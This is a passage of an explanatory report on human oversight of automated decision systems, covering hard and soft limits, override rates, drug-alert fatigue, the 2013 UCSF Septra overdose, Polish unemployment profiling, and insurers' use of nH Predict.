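For the flight limits, a wrong refusal may be as bad as a wrong action, since either can destroy the aircraft. If *H* and *C* are equal, the formula reduces to (1 − *q*)*m* > *q*. Hard limits are then better if pilots would override a soft limit in a fatal mistake more often than they would need to exceed it to save the aircraft. Lauber argues that loss of control and flying into the ground cause the most deaths, which supports hard limits because they help with both. But nobody knows *q* for emergencies that have not happened yet, which may be why the two companies still disagree.

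Using hard stops sparingly may also help hospitals get clinicians to accept them. One study in a review covered by TechTarget found that clinicians probably accepted hard stops because they were infrequent.

### Second-person release and emergency access

Many gates need something between a warning that one person can dismiss and a block that nobody can lift in time. One option is to let a second person lift the block. That person has to be on duty, know enough about the case and learn that it is waiting. In Philadelphia, the pharmacist learned of a blocked order only if the clinician phoned. It would be safer for the software to put each blocked order straight into the pharmacist's queue and alert someone else if the pharmacist hasn't responded by a set deadline.

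At Citigroup, a second person had to release orders that the trading system suspended. The desk responsible handed over its work because of planned leave at 08:48 that morning, eight minutes before the pop-up. The colleagues who took over normally watched clients' orders, and they did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Those alerts were for information only, so selling continued while nobody responded. When the system suspended an order, its remaining shares stayed unsold while nobody responded.

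If the hospital can foresee an exception, it may not need a second person. The pneumonia option in Philadelphia let clinicians override the gate immediately for one known reason. Clinicians could learn which reason works and enter it even when it isn't true, but the option was used only seven times in the whole trial, which doesn't suggest that this happened.

Emergency access lets the operator override a block alone and immediately, but only through an unusual action that is hard to do by accident. On the MD-90 airliner, pilots can get extra thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar. For Airbus, Rogers proposed keeping the hard limits, which had done well in the flight test, and adding a button to override them. In one version, the first press would raise the load limit from 2.5 to 3 g and the second to 3.5 g. Lauber objected that the extra load could turn an approaching stall into a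 real one, and that there were no data for teaching pilots when to press the button. The second objection also applies outside aviation, because staff need to know in advance what counts as an emergency.

In a hospital, emergency access could let a doctor order the first dose immediately but require a pharmacist to review the order before the second. An urgent patient then doesn't wait, and a mistake affects only one dose. This won't work for drugs where a single dose can do serious harm. The same exception would have been pointless at Citigroup, since hardly any sale of that size is too urgent for a colleague to review first.

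Whichever form an organisation chooses, it also has to control who can change the limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup traders using another system had changed a limit on trade size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, and did not know they needed it. Of these changes, 31 raised the limit. If operators can raise a limit themselves, they can override a hard stop by changing the limit first. Temporary changes can also go unreviewed for years. Citigroup's system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in the volatile markets of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 incident, when the firm reversed it.

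The prescribing software should probably refuse some orders and only warn about others. If the doctor types 800 milligrams of the blood thinner instead of 80, a refusal makes sense. Hardly any patient needs ten times the usual dose, the bleeding could be fatal, and the software can check the dose against the patient's weight. A pharmacist can still release the order if there is a good reason. A warning is enough for the twice-daily order, because kidneys often recover and the software has only a kidney test from two days ago. If the hospital wants a second opinion, the pharmacist can check that order after the first dose has gone to the ward.

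## What keeps an override usable in daily work?

Even with a well-chosen gate and a clear screen, a doctor may stop overriding the software when it is wrong. They may have no time to check the dose, or they may worry about what a manager will say, and neither problem changes how the override button looks.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that people who oversee a system can reliably reduce its risks only if they meet four conditions. The last column applies these conditions to the prescribing software.

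| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail with the button still there |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The operator can make a real difference to the system or its effects. | The doctor changes the dose, but an overnight update restores the old one. |
| Epistemic access | The operator knows enough about the situation, the options and their effects. | The screen gives the dose but not the date of the kidney test. |
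| Self-control | The operator can choose a course of action and carry it out. | The doctor is eleven hours into a shift and no longer taking in the alerts. |
| Fitting intentions | The operator wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. | The ward rewards doctors for clearing orders quickly. |

Sterz and colleagues treat these conditions as matters of degree, so what counts as enough depends on the job. They also argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing the risk if and only if that person meets the first three conditions, though they warn against reading this as a legal definition.

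### How people lose each condition

Staff at the UK border lost causal power in October 2024, when the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, introduced a watch-list system called Helios. A dedicated team had previously corrected wrong records in real time, but under Helios only the owner of the original data could do so. According to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, staff sent the old team 87 correction requests in the first ten days, though it could no longer make corrections. Staff were also told to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to say whose record was wrong. A temporary reporting system arrived more than a year later. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to make a difference.

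Losing causal power may also affect how well people think they understand the situation. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. These feelings don't show that the participants actually knew less.

Extra information doesn't always help people judge an AI system's recommendations. A 2025 report on oversight by the EDPS, the EU data protection supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately.

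Self-control can fail from boredom as well as fatigue. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. The driver could have taken over, but Uber had done too little to make sure the driver was paying attention.

An employer can change what operators are trying to achieve, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme from 2016 to 2019. Software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and staff were supposed to check the resulting debt notices. According to the EDPS, many staff sent the notices without a proper review because management set targets for the number sent and gave less weight to accuracy. Operators' goals can also conflict without bad management. A recruiter who has to hire the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's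 ranking may find that the two duties require different shortlists.

### Poland's unemployment profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software scored 24 items, eight from existing records and 16 from an interview with a counsellor. About a third of people landed in the third profile, which shut them out of the regular programmes. They had no right to appeal the profile, so the counsellor's power to change it was an important protection.

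Counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, according to government figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. But 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one profile, so not knowing about the option can't fully explain the low rate. The figures are compatible because the average counsellor had 234 clients, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two.

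Changing a profile took longer than accepting it and left the counsellor more exposed. The software required a typed justification, and a message highlighted in green reminded the counsellor that the system recorded every change. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. A justification that took three minutes to type would have lengthened that interview by more than half.

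The EDPS reports that counsellors lacked clear guidelines on when and how to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Counsellors also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. In many areas the computer's result was effectively the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

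The training materials gave one reason for changing a profile, a mismatch between a person's attitude and their answers. This directed the counsellor's suspicion at the unemployed person rather than the software.

The 0.58% also leaves out much of the counsellors' influence. They asked open questions and then chose the closest answer from a fixed list, which the unemployed person could not see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose only problem was having no address. Choices like this could change the score before there was anything to override, and the software kept no record of the reasons. More overrides would not always have helped the unemployed, either. Counsellors described, for example, making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

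*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it. A course on automation bias would not have fixed most of these problems. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have decided which data the system could use.

### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

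A UK immigration tool also appears to make disagreement more work. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends the next action for staff to consider in a person's case. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about it through freedom-of-information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change their minds after accepting than after rejecting. Privacy International argues that, with heavy targets and backlogs, this encourages officials to approve recommendations without proper thought.

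The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which ruled on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, sets out the Home Office's position. The Home Office said that there were no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encouraged staff to reject any they thought inappropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation did not trigger the action, because someone still had to enter it in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this account and said that the user guides supported it. But the ICO was ruling on disclosure, so it did not need to find out how often staff reject recommendations or how carefully they read them.

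The two accounts are compatible. The Home Office can make acceptances quicker than rejections without having a target for them, and it does not dispute the rule about explanations in its published reply. Entering the action separately could be a useful second check if the official thinks about the case again, but it adds little if they just copy the recommendation across. A random check of accepted recommendations would help show which of these happens. The annual check the Home Office described covers the tool's data and rules instead. The question is still relevant because Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, lists IPIC among the AI systems the UK is trialling or using in immigration.

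Written reasons can reveal why a system is going wrong, so abolishing them would be a mistake. The software could instead pick a small random share of cases before the official decides, and require a reason in those cases whether the official accepts or rejects the recommendation. In the remaining cases, either choice would take one click. The organisation would get fewer explanations of rejections, but officials would no longer save time by agreeing.

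### Measures that may help

In May 2026, the EDPS published a self-assessment list for EU institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It recommends many ways to support operators but doesn't cite evidence for each one. The cases and experiments here provide mostly indirect evidence.

The EDPS recommends that the operator's task description explicitly mention the power to override. The Polish ministry officially allowed counsellors to change profiles, but some managers forbade it anyway, so formal permission is not enough. A line in the job description would at least give a counsellor something to show such a manager.

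**Protection from reprisal.** Polish counsellors' fears are a good reason to protect people who override, but they aren't evidence that protection works. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, described in the EDPS's 2025 report, suggests that a promise not to punish anyone may achieve little by itself. The experiment covered hiring and lending. Some of the 1,400 professionals who took part worked with an AI designed to reduce bias, and others with one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Staff may therefore need to hear that the company wants them to override unfair recommendations.

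**Workload limits.** The EDPS recommends a maximum number of cases per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after demanding decisions. According to a 2017 paper it cites, automation bias can get worse when time is short. This supports limiting cases per shift, though the paper did not test any particular limit. The limit should depend on how long a proper check takes. If each check takes ten minutes, an operator can do 42 in seven hours. If a manager assigns 65 cases, about a third of them will not get a proper check.

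Too little work can also be a problem if it bores the operator. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy, and the EDPS recommends rotating operators between tasks.

**Power to halt the system.** Operators should be able to pause the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without risking their jobs. The call workers in Allegheny County did not seem to realise that their tool was broken, so this power would probably not have helped them. At the UK border, the 87 correction requests might have revealed a general fault. A hospital also needs a way to order drugs without the software, or nobody will dare to halt it.

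**Practice without the system.** The EDPS recommends testing operators periodically without the system's help. The results would show them how accurate they are on their own, which might have helped participants in the heart-sound study stand by their correct answers. That study was too short to show whether people lose skills over years of working with a system, or whether practice prevents that loss.

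**Planted errors.** An organisation can deliberately insert wrong outputs and record how many of them operators catch and how quickly. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors in training were later better at spotting them on the real system, though they note that the benefits of training seem inconsistent across studies. This research supports drills more than planting errors in daily work, where operators who know about the practice may be unusually alert.

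Planted errors must not harm anyone. If the prescribing software plants a wrong dose, it should hold the order and tell the doctor about the error as soon as they sign. The organisation also needs to plant enough errors to estimate how often doctors catch them. If a doctor catches 12 of 20, their estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Pooling results across a team is therefore safer than ranking individual doctors.

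**Review of logged overrides.** The EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override, and auditing a sample of all decisions, such as 10%. The Polish case shows that a log can also deter people from overriding. Whether it does probably depends on who reads the log and what they do with it. The EDPS wants failures to be investigated for their underlying cause, without scapegoating anyone. One way to encourage this would be to remove operators' names from the log and give it to a team that improves the system, not to the operators' line managers.

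The sample should include plenty of decisions in which the operator agreed with the system, because those contain the errors the operator missed. At the Polish rate, 10,000 decisions would include 58 overrides, and a 10% random sample would contain about six of them. Reviewers could easily check all 58 and use the random sample to look for errors among the decisions operators accepted.

### Why the override rate misleads

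A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that its operators have given up. Suppose two hospital wards each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with different systems:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 8 | 8 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 80% | 80% |
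| Share of the system's errors caught | 80% | 8% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 4 | 94 |

The wards have the same override rate, and their overrides are equally likely to be right. Yet Ward B ends up with more than 20 times as many wrong decisions, and a manager who followed up every override would not see this difference. To find it, the manager would have to plant errors or check outputs that the doctors accepted.

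A high override rate is ambiguous too. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. The EDPS lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator, which is fine as long as managers don't make it a target. If they demand a 5% override rate, staff can reach it by rejecting correct outputs.

It would be better to report the rate alongside these measures:

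- The share of planted errors that operators catch, and the share of correct outputs that they override.
- The time they spend on each case, separately for acceptances and overrides.
- What happens after overrides, and after a sample of acceptances.
- How often operators say, in an anonymous survey, that they disagreed with the system but accepted its output.

An experienced doctor can check a simple dose in seconds, so a short time per case doesn't by itself show that the doctor skipped the check. But if a doctor takes three seconds or less to accept a dose that depends on kidney function, and never opens the kidney result, they probably haven't checked the dose.

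Outcomes can mislead when judging an override because nobody sees what would have happened without it. If a doctor changes the software's suggested blood thinner dose from once to twice a day and the patient recovers, once a day might have worked as well. One solution is to ask a second doctor which dose they would choose, without telling them which one the software suggested.

A survey can reveal dissatisfaction that doesn't show up in the override rate. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of Polish job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The 0.58% override rate therefore didn't show that they agreed with the system's results.

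### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policy documents and argues that requiring human oversight may make things worse if people cannot oversee algorithms as policymakers intend. The requirement reassures people, so the algorithm gets less scrutiny while its faults remain. Green therefore wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them to do it.

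The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 report gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments and sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect ones. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. Oversight can also come too late. If software wrongly picks someone out for arrest and a police officer releases them afterwards, the person has still been through an arrest.

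Under the checklist, an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention "to function correctly or to avoid harmful outcomes" until it has dealt with those risks. This is a sensible rule, though the EDPS doesn't define "frequent". It also shouldn't apply to every system that people often override. Doctors may regularly adjust a suggested starting dose to suit the patient and still find the suggestion convenient.

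The rule could backfire if organisations applied it only after deployment. A manager who knows that frequent overrides could get the system withdrawn has a reason to discourage them, and the resulting low override rate would make a bad system look safe. Organisations should therefore test the system and its operators together before deployment, with planted errors and a normal workload.

Such a test can also be used to calculate how accurate the system has to be. Even if operators never reject a correct output, the errors they miss still contribute *e*(1 − *h*) to the joint error rate. Suppose a hospital will accept wrong doses in at most 1% of orders. If its doctors catch half of the software's errors, the software can be wrong in up to 2% of orders. If they catch only 8%, as on Ward B, the limit is about 1.1%, close to the 1% that would apply with no doctor checking.

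## Who holds control in hospitals and health insurance?

A hospital prescription passes through a doctor, a pharmacist, a nurse and several pieces of software before the patient receives the drug. Any of them can stop a bad dose, but each person may assume that a colleague or the software has already checked it. With health insurance, staff at an organisation outside the hospital also decide whether to pay for the care a doctor recommends.

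### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was due to take one pill of the antibiotic Septra. A nurse gave the patient 38½ pills, which most accounts round to 39. Hours later the patient had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, reconstructed the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

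The ordering software dosed children under 40 kilograms by weight, according to EyeWorld (2017). In Wachter's account, the physician first ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 193 milligrams for this patient. The pills contained 160 milligrams, and the difference was too large for the pharmacist to round without asking, so the pharmacist told the physician to reorder the drug at 160 milligrams. The physician typed 160, but the screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram. Because the patient weighed about 38.6 kilograms, the order came to roughly 6,180 milligrams.

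The order that led to the wrong dose had the right number, 160, but the wrong unit. The Incidental Economist's *Our safer, yet imperfect, automated systems* calls this a mode error and compares it to typing with caps lock on. A check for mistyped numbers might have missed it, because the pharmacist had asked for 160. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) blames the electronic record for the dose, and a later passage of The Hospitalist mistakenly blames one wrong number in a single field.

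Everyone who handled the order afterwards had some reason to think the dose was safe.

| Step | Warning sign | Reason to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The physician signs | An overdose alert | The pharmacist had just supplied the figure, and colleagues had advised ignoring alerts |
| The pharmacist approves | Another alert | The order had come back with a physician's signature, as requested |
| The robot packs the pills | None that it could detect | It counts out whatever the order specifies |
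| The nurse gives the pills | Enough pills to fill half a cup | The barcode scanner confirmed the dose |

The nurse came closest to stopping the overdose. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the nurse thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. The nurse then scanned the first pill, saw that the order did call for that many pills, and wondered whether the patient was in a research programme. EyeWorld adds that the nurse had only given this antibiotic as a liquid or into a vein, so had no clear idea how many pills were normal.

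The scanner compares the pill with the order, so it can catch the wrong drug but not a wrong order. The nurse took the scan as an independent check of the dose, but it only confirmed that the pills matched the physician's mistaken order. The robot had removed another check, though no one had decided to remove it. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), a surgeon's commentary on the case, argues that twenty years earlier a pharmacist counting out the pills by hand would probably have questioned them.

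Skeptical Scalpel lists several other causes that the hospital's own investigation found. The ordering program was too complex, the nurse was covering an unfamiliar ward, the pharmacy was busy and full of distractions, and the culture may have discouraged people from questioning their seniors or the computer. Wachter still thinks hospitals are much safer with computers, and this case doesn't contradict that. Paper orders had their own problems, such as illegible handwriting, which the software largely removed.

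### Why clinicians override most drug alerts

The physician's colleagues had said to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site. The advice was wrong for that order, but it fairly describes how hospitals work. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that a large hospital in Alabama had 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023 and that prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

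Most of these alerts carried little information. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had taken the drug before. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, which suggests that many no longer read the alerts closely. The software required a reason for each override, but physicians told the researchers informally that they often pick a meaningless one. The most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", so a reviewer who trusted the log would conclude that prescribers had made thousands of careful decisions.

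Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, because those patients had apparently tolerated the drug. The lower figure is safer because it covers only patients who received the drug after staff had recorded the allergy. The higher figure adds patients who had received it only before then, and for some of them that dose may have revealed the allergy.

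Even a large cut in the number of alerts might barely change the override rate. If the hospital removed 52% of the alerts but kept all 1,074 that prescribers accepted, prescribers would still override about 98% of those that remained. Each patient would trigger about five alerts instead of eleven, which would save time, but prescribers would still learn that the right response is nearly always to dismiss the alert.

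A high override rate would be harmless if the overrides were right. Reviewers who have checked them reach very different answers depending on the type of alert:

- In a study of Boston outpatient clinics, clinicians overrode 52% of alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*. On those figures, about a quarter of all alerts met an inappropriate override.
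- PSNet summarises a study of nearly 340,000 overrides in hospital. Nearly all those of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most of those concerning kidney function or age were not.
- *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. In a sample of 307, allergy alerts were among those most often overridden inappropriately, the reverse of the American result.

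The first two studies are older, and the second involved software the hospital built itself. The disagreement over allergy alerts probably arises because each hospital's software defines a match differently, so no single figure for "appropriate overrides" would apply well across hospitals. The result on kidney alerts matters for the doctor ordering a twice-daily blood thinner, who is right to dismiss the warning. Most clinicians in the hospital study who dismissed a similar warning were wrong to do so.

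Hospitals have some reason to keep bad alerts, because whoever dismisses an alert without reading it still takes some of the blame if a patient is harmed. PSNet notes that software developers have been reluctant to remove bad alerts because they fear being liable if a patient is then harmed.

### Finding faulty alerts

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for allergies and drug interactions, and found that eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The team ranked alerts by how often staff overrode them, looked for sudden changes, and asked a panel of more than 30 experts why each alert existed and why people ignored it.

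Some of the faults were simple. An alert for physicians to verify a patient's home medicines fired when they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. An alert for nurses to arrange a suicide assessment fired when depression appeared somewhere in the patient's history, even if the patient had come in for something else, and staff overrode it 98% of the time. Several other alerts existed mainly to meet regulatory requirements, which makes them harder to remove.

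An alert can also go wrong without any change to its software. In April 2023, overrides of a warning about infection precautions rose sharply. Engineers found no error in its logic. The alert would have passed a test in March, but the clinic had since stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, so the old rule no longer matched what staff did.

The ranking finds alerts that fire too often, but it misses alerts that should have fired and didn't, and it gives little weight to rare alerts that are nearly always wrong. A hospital would need to run test orders with known errors to find either kind.

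A high override rate can also hide an alert's benefits. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a warning for primary care doctors whose patients had kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode the alert in 60% of its 1,243 appearances and postponed it in another 15%. Yet half of the patients in the alert group received treatment in line with its advice, compared with 35% in the group whose doctors never saw it. Some doctors apparently closed the alert, thought about it, and ordered the recommended drug later in the visit.

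The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart. One doctor typed "Never met him yet. This field is too early" as the reason for an override. The paper calls the alert a hard stop, but doctors could pass it by giving any listed reason, or by choosing "remind me next visit" without giving a reason.

The alert also came with orders already ticked. Samal and colleagues reviewed eight prescriptions that doctors later cancelled as errors, and in four of them the doctor seems to have accepted the software's advice without noticing. Only the patients caught these four mistakes. One wrote in to ask about a blood-pressure drug on their list that they had never taken.

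### When a nurse disagrees with the alert

Much of the research on overrides concerns prescribers, who can usually dismiss a warning on their own, but nurses often can't. Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes an experienced cancer nurse in California who received an alert that a patient might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The nurse was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. Hospital rules required the nurse to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception. The nurse feared discipline if the exception turned out to be a mistake, so the nurse followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood.

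Matthew Perrone of the Associated Press described a more dangerous case in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025). A sepsis alert at a hospital in Nevada called for a large, fast infusion of fluid. The nurse found that the patient was on dialysis, so their kidneys might not be able to clear the fluid. A supervising nurse said to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slower infusion only because a doctor nearby stepped in.

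Both stories come from the nurses involved, and neither is evidence of how often alerts like these are wrong. Nurses are also less likely to tell a reporter about doubting an alert that proved correct. Under the rule they describe, the nurse knew enough to object but had to carry out the treatment unless a doctor, who might not be in the room, authorized a departure from it. The alert was advisory for the doctor and close to a command for the nurse, so whether "the clinician" can override it depends on which clinician is meant.

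The San Francisco nurse had a different problem, since no one had barred the nurse from withholding the pills. The nurse had doubts but little experience with the drug in this form, and asking meant interrupting a busy colleague. Wider formal authority might not have helped much, but a pharmacist on the phone probably would have.

Requiring a doctor's approval makes some sense for sepsis, since delay can kill and a nurse who wrongly dismisses an alert may cause more harm than an unnecessary blood test does. It makes less sense for the infusion. The hospital could treat the steps of the protocol separately. The blood test would go ahead before anyone had answered the nurse's objection, but the nurse could hold the infusion for a few minutes while a doctor comes to look. The hospital would then need someone who must answer that call at once, because a longer hold would cause the delay that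 the protocol was meant to prevent.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In hospital, the person who disagrees with the software can at least see the patient, unlike an insurer's reviewer for a Medicare Advantage plan. Private insurers run these plans for the US government's health programme for older people and review whether each stay in a nursing facility is medically necessary. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families accuse the country's largest health insurer of letting an algorithm, nH Predict, decide when that care should end.

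The company's account of the process is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It has four steps:

1. nH Predict estimates how long the patient will stay and what help they will need afterwards, based on similar patients.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, sets dates for reviewing the stay. The coordinator may use the estimate but is responsible for the schedule.
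3. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a physician. Coordinators cannot deny coverage.
4. The physician decides whether the stay still meets Medicare's criteria. According to the company, physicians do not rely on nH Predict for this.

This arrangement is sensible on paper. One person can approve care, but refusing it requires a second, better qualified person. This reverses the prescribing example, where the doctor could agree with the software without help but needed help to disagree.

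The plaintiffs describe very different pressure on the same staff, alleging in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated. The allegation about the target comes from an investigation by the news site STAT, as Healthcare Finance News also reported. One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so such a target would only make sense as an average over many patients. A coordinator could then approve an extra week for one patient, but would need to shorten other patients' stays to meet the target.

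In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies both allegations. No court has yet decided who is right.

The plaintiffs also say that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, but this claim is much weaker than it sounds because it is based on the share of appealed denials that were overturned. They say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. If both figures were right, appeals would have shown that about 0.18% of denials were wrong, but not whether the others were. The 0.2% comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans people buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

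Comparing similar patients who received different nH Predict estimates would reveal more than checking how often coverage ended on the projected day. If coordinators use the estimate to choose review dates, denials will cluster around those dates even when every physician decides independently, because a physician can end coverage only when somebody asks for a decision. If patients with shorter estimates lost coverage sooner at the same stage of recovery, the estimate was affecting more than the review dates. Records of how often coordinators approved days beyond the estimate, and what happened to those coordinators, would be direct evidence about the alleged target.

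Some of this may come out in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge at least partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

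The treating doctor cannot override the decision at any point in this process. The patient can appeal, first to the insurer, then twice to an independent review organisation, then to a judge and finally to a Medicare council. These appeals are hard for somebody recovering from a broken leg, who must either leave the facility or risk paying for each day they wait.

### Rules for insurers' algorithms

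Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services launched a pilot approval program called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and planned to run it until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for services that the agency considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A doctor can skip the request, but then faces a review before Medicare pays.

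Under WISeR's rules, a licensed clinician has to make any decision against coverage. However, the companies that employ these clinicians earn a share of the money Medicare saves when care is averted, which gives them an incentive to refuse coverage. The agency also ties the companies' pay to quality measures, which may weaken this incentive but doesn't remove it.

Several states have passed laws limiting the use of software to deny care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may make that decision. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgment.

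The California law covers delaying care as well as denying it. This matters because a program that never refuses a request could still hold it for a week or sort it into a slow queue, leaving the patient without care in the meantime. It is less clear whether software delays care if it only suggests an early review date and a human then asks for more records.

These laws also leave out many older patients, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. The same override defeated most of the claims against UnitedHealth. Medicare also requires a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds. All of these rules specify who must sign a denial, but none specifies how long that person must spend on it, so a physician who approves a hundred prepared denials in an afternoon might satisfy some of them.

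### The FDA's test for software that advises clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
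- It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition concerns control. Under the FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, a developer should explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and what its limits are. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician has no time to review this information. Since the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that fails the conditions is still legal, but it may need to meet the rules for devices.

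The prescribing software would have a good case for exemption if it showed the age of the kidney test beside its suggested dose. But the exemption criteria mostly cover the recommendation, not blocks on ordering a different dose. A doctor may fully understand why the software suggested a dose and still be unable to order another one.

The test also requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not that they do so. The calculation behind the San Francisco overdose was very easy to review. It multiplied 160 by the patient's weight, and anyone who looked at the unit could have seen the mistake. Most insurance software falls outside the test because the same Act separately excludes programs that handle claims and benefit eligibility.

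### Changes to order screens, alerts and insurance reviews

An order screen should show the dose in the form that someone will handle. "38½ pills; the usual dose is 1" is harder to miss than a small "mg/kg" after a familiar number. When a pharmacist asks for a correction, the software could return the corrected order in the intended unit for the physician to sign, so the physician doesn't have to fill in the form again. An order for 38 times the usual dose meets the conditions for a hard stop that a second person can release.

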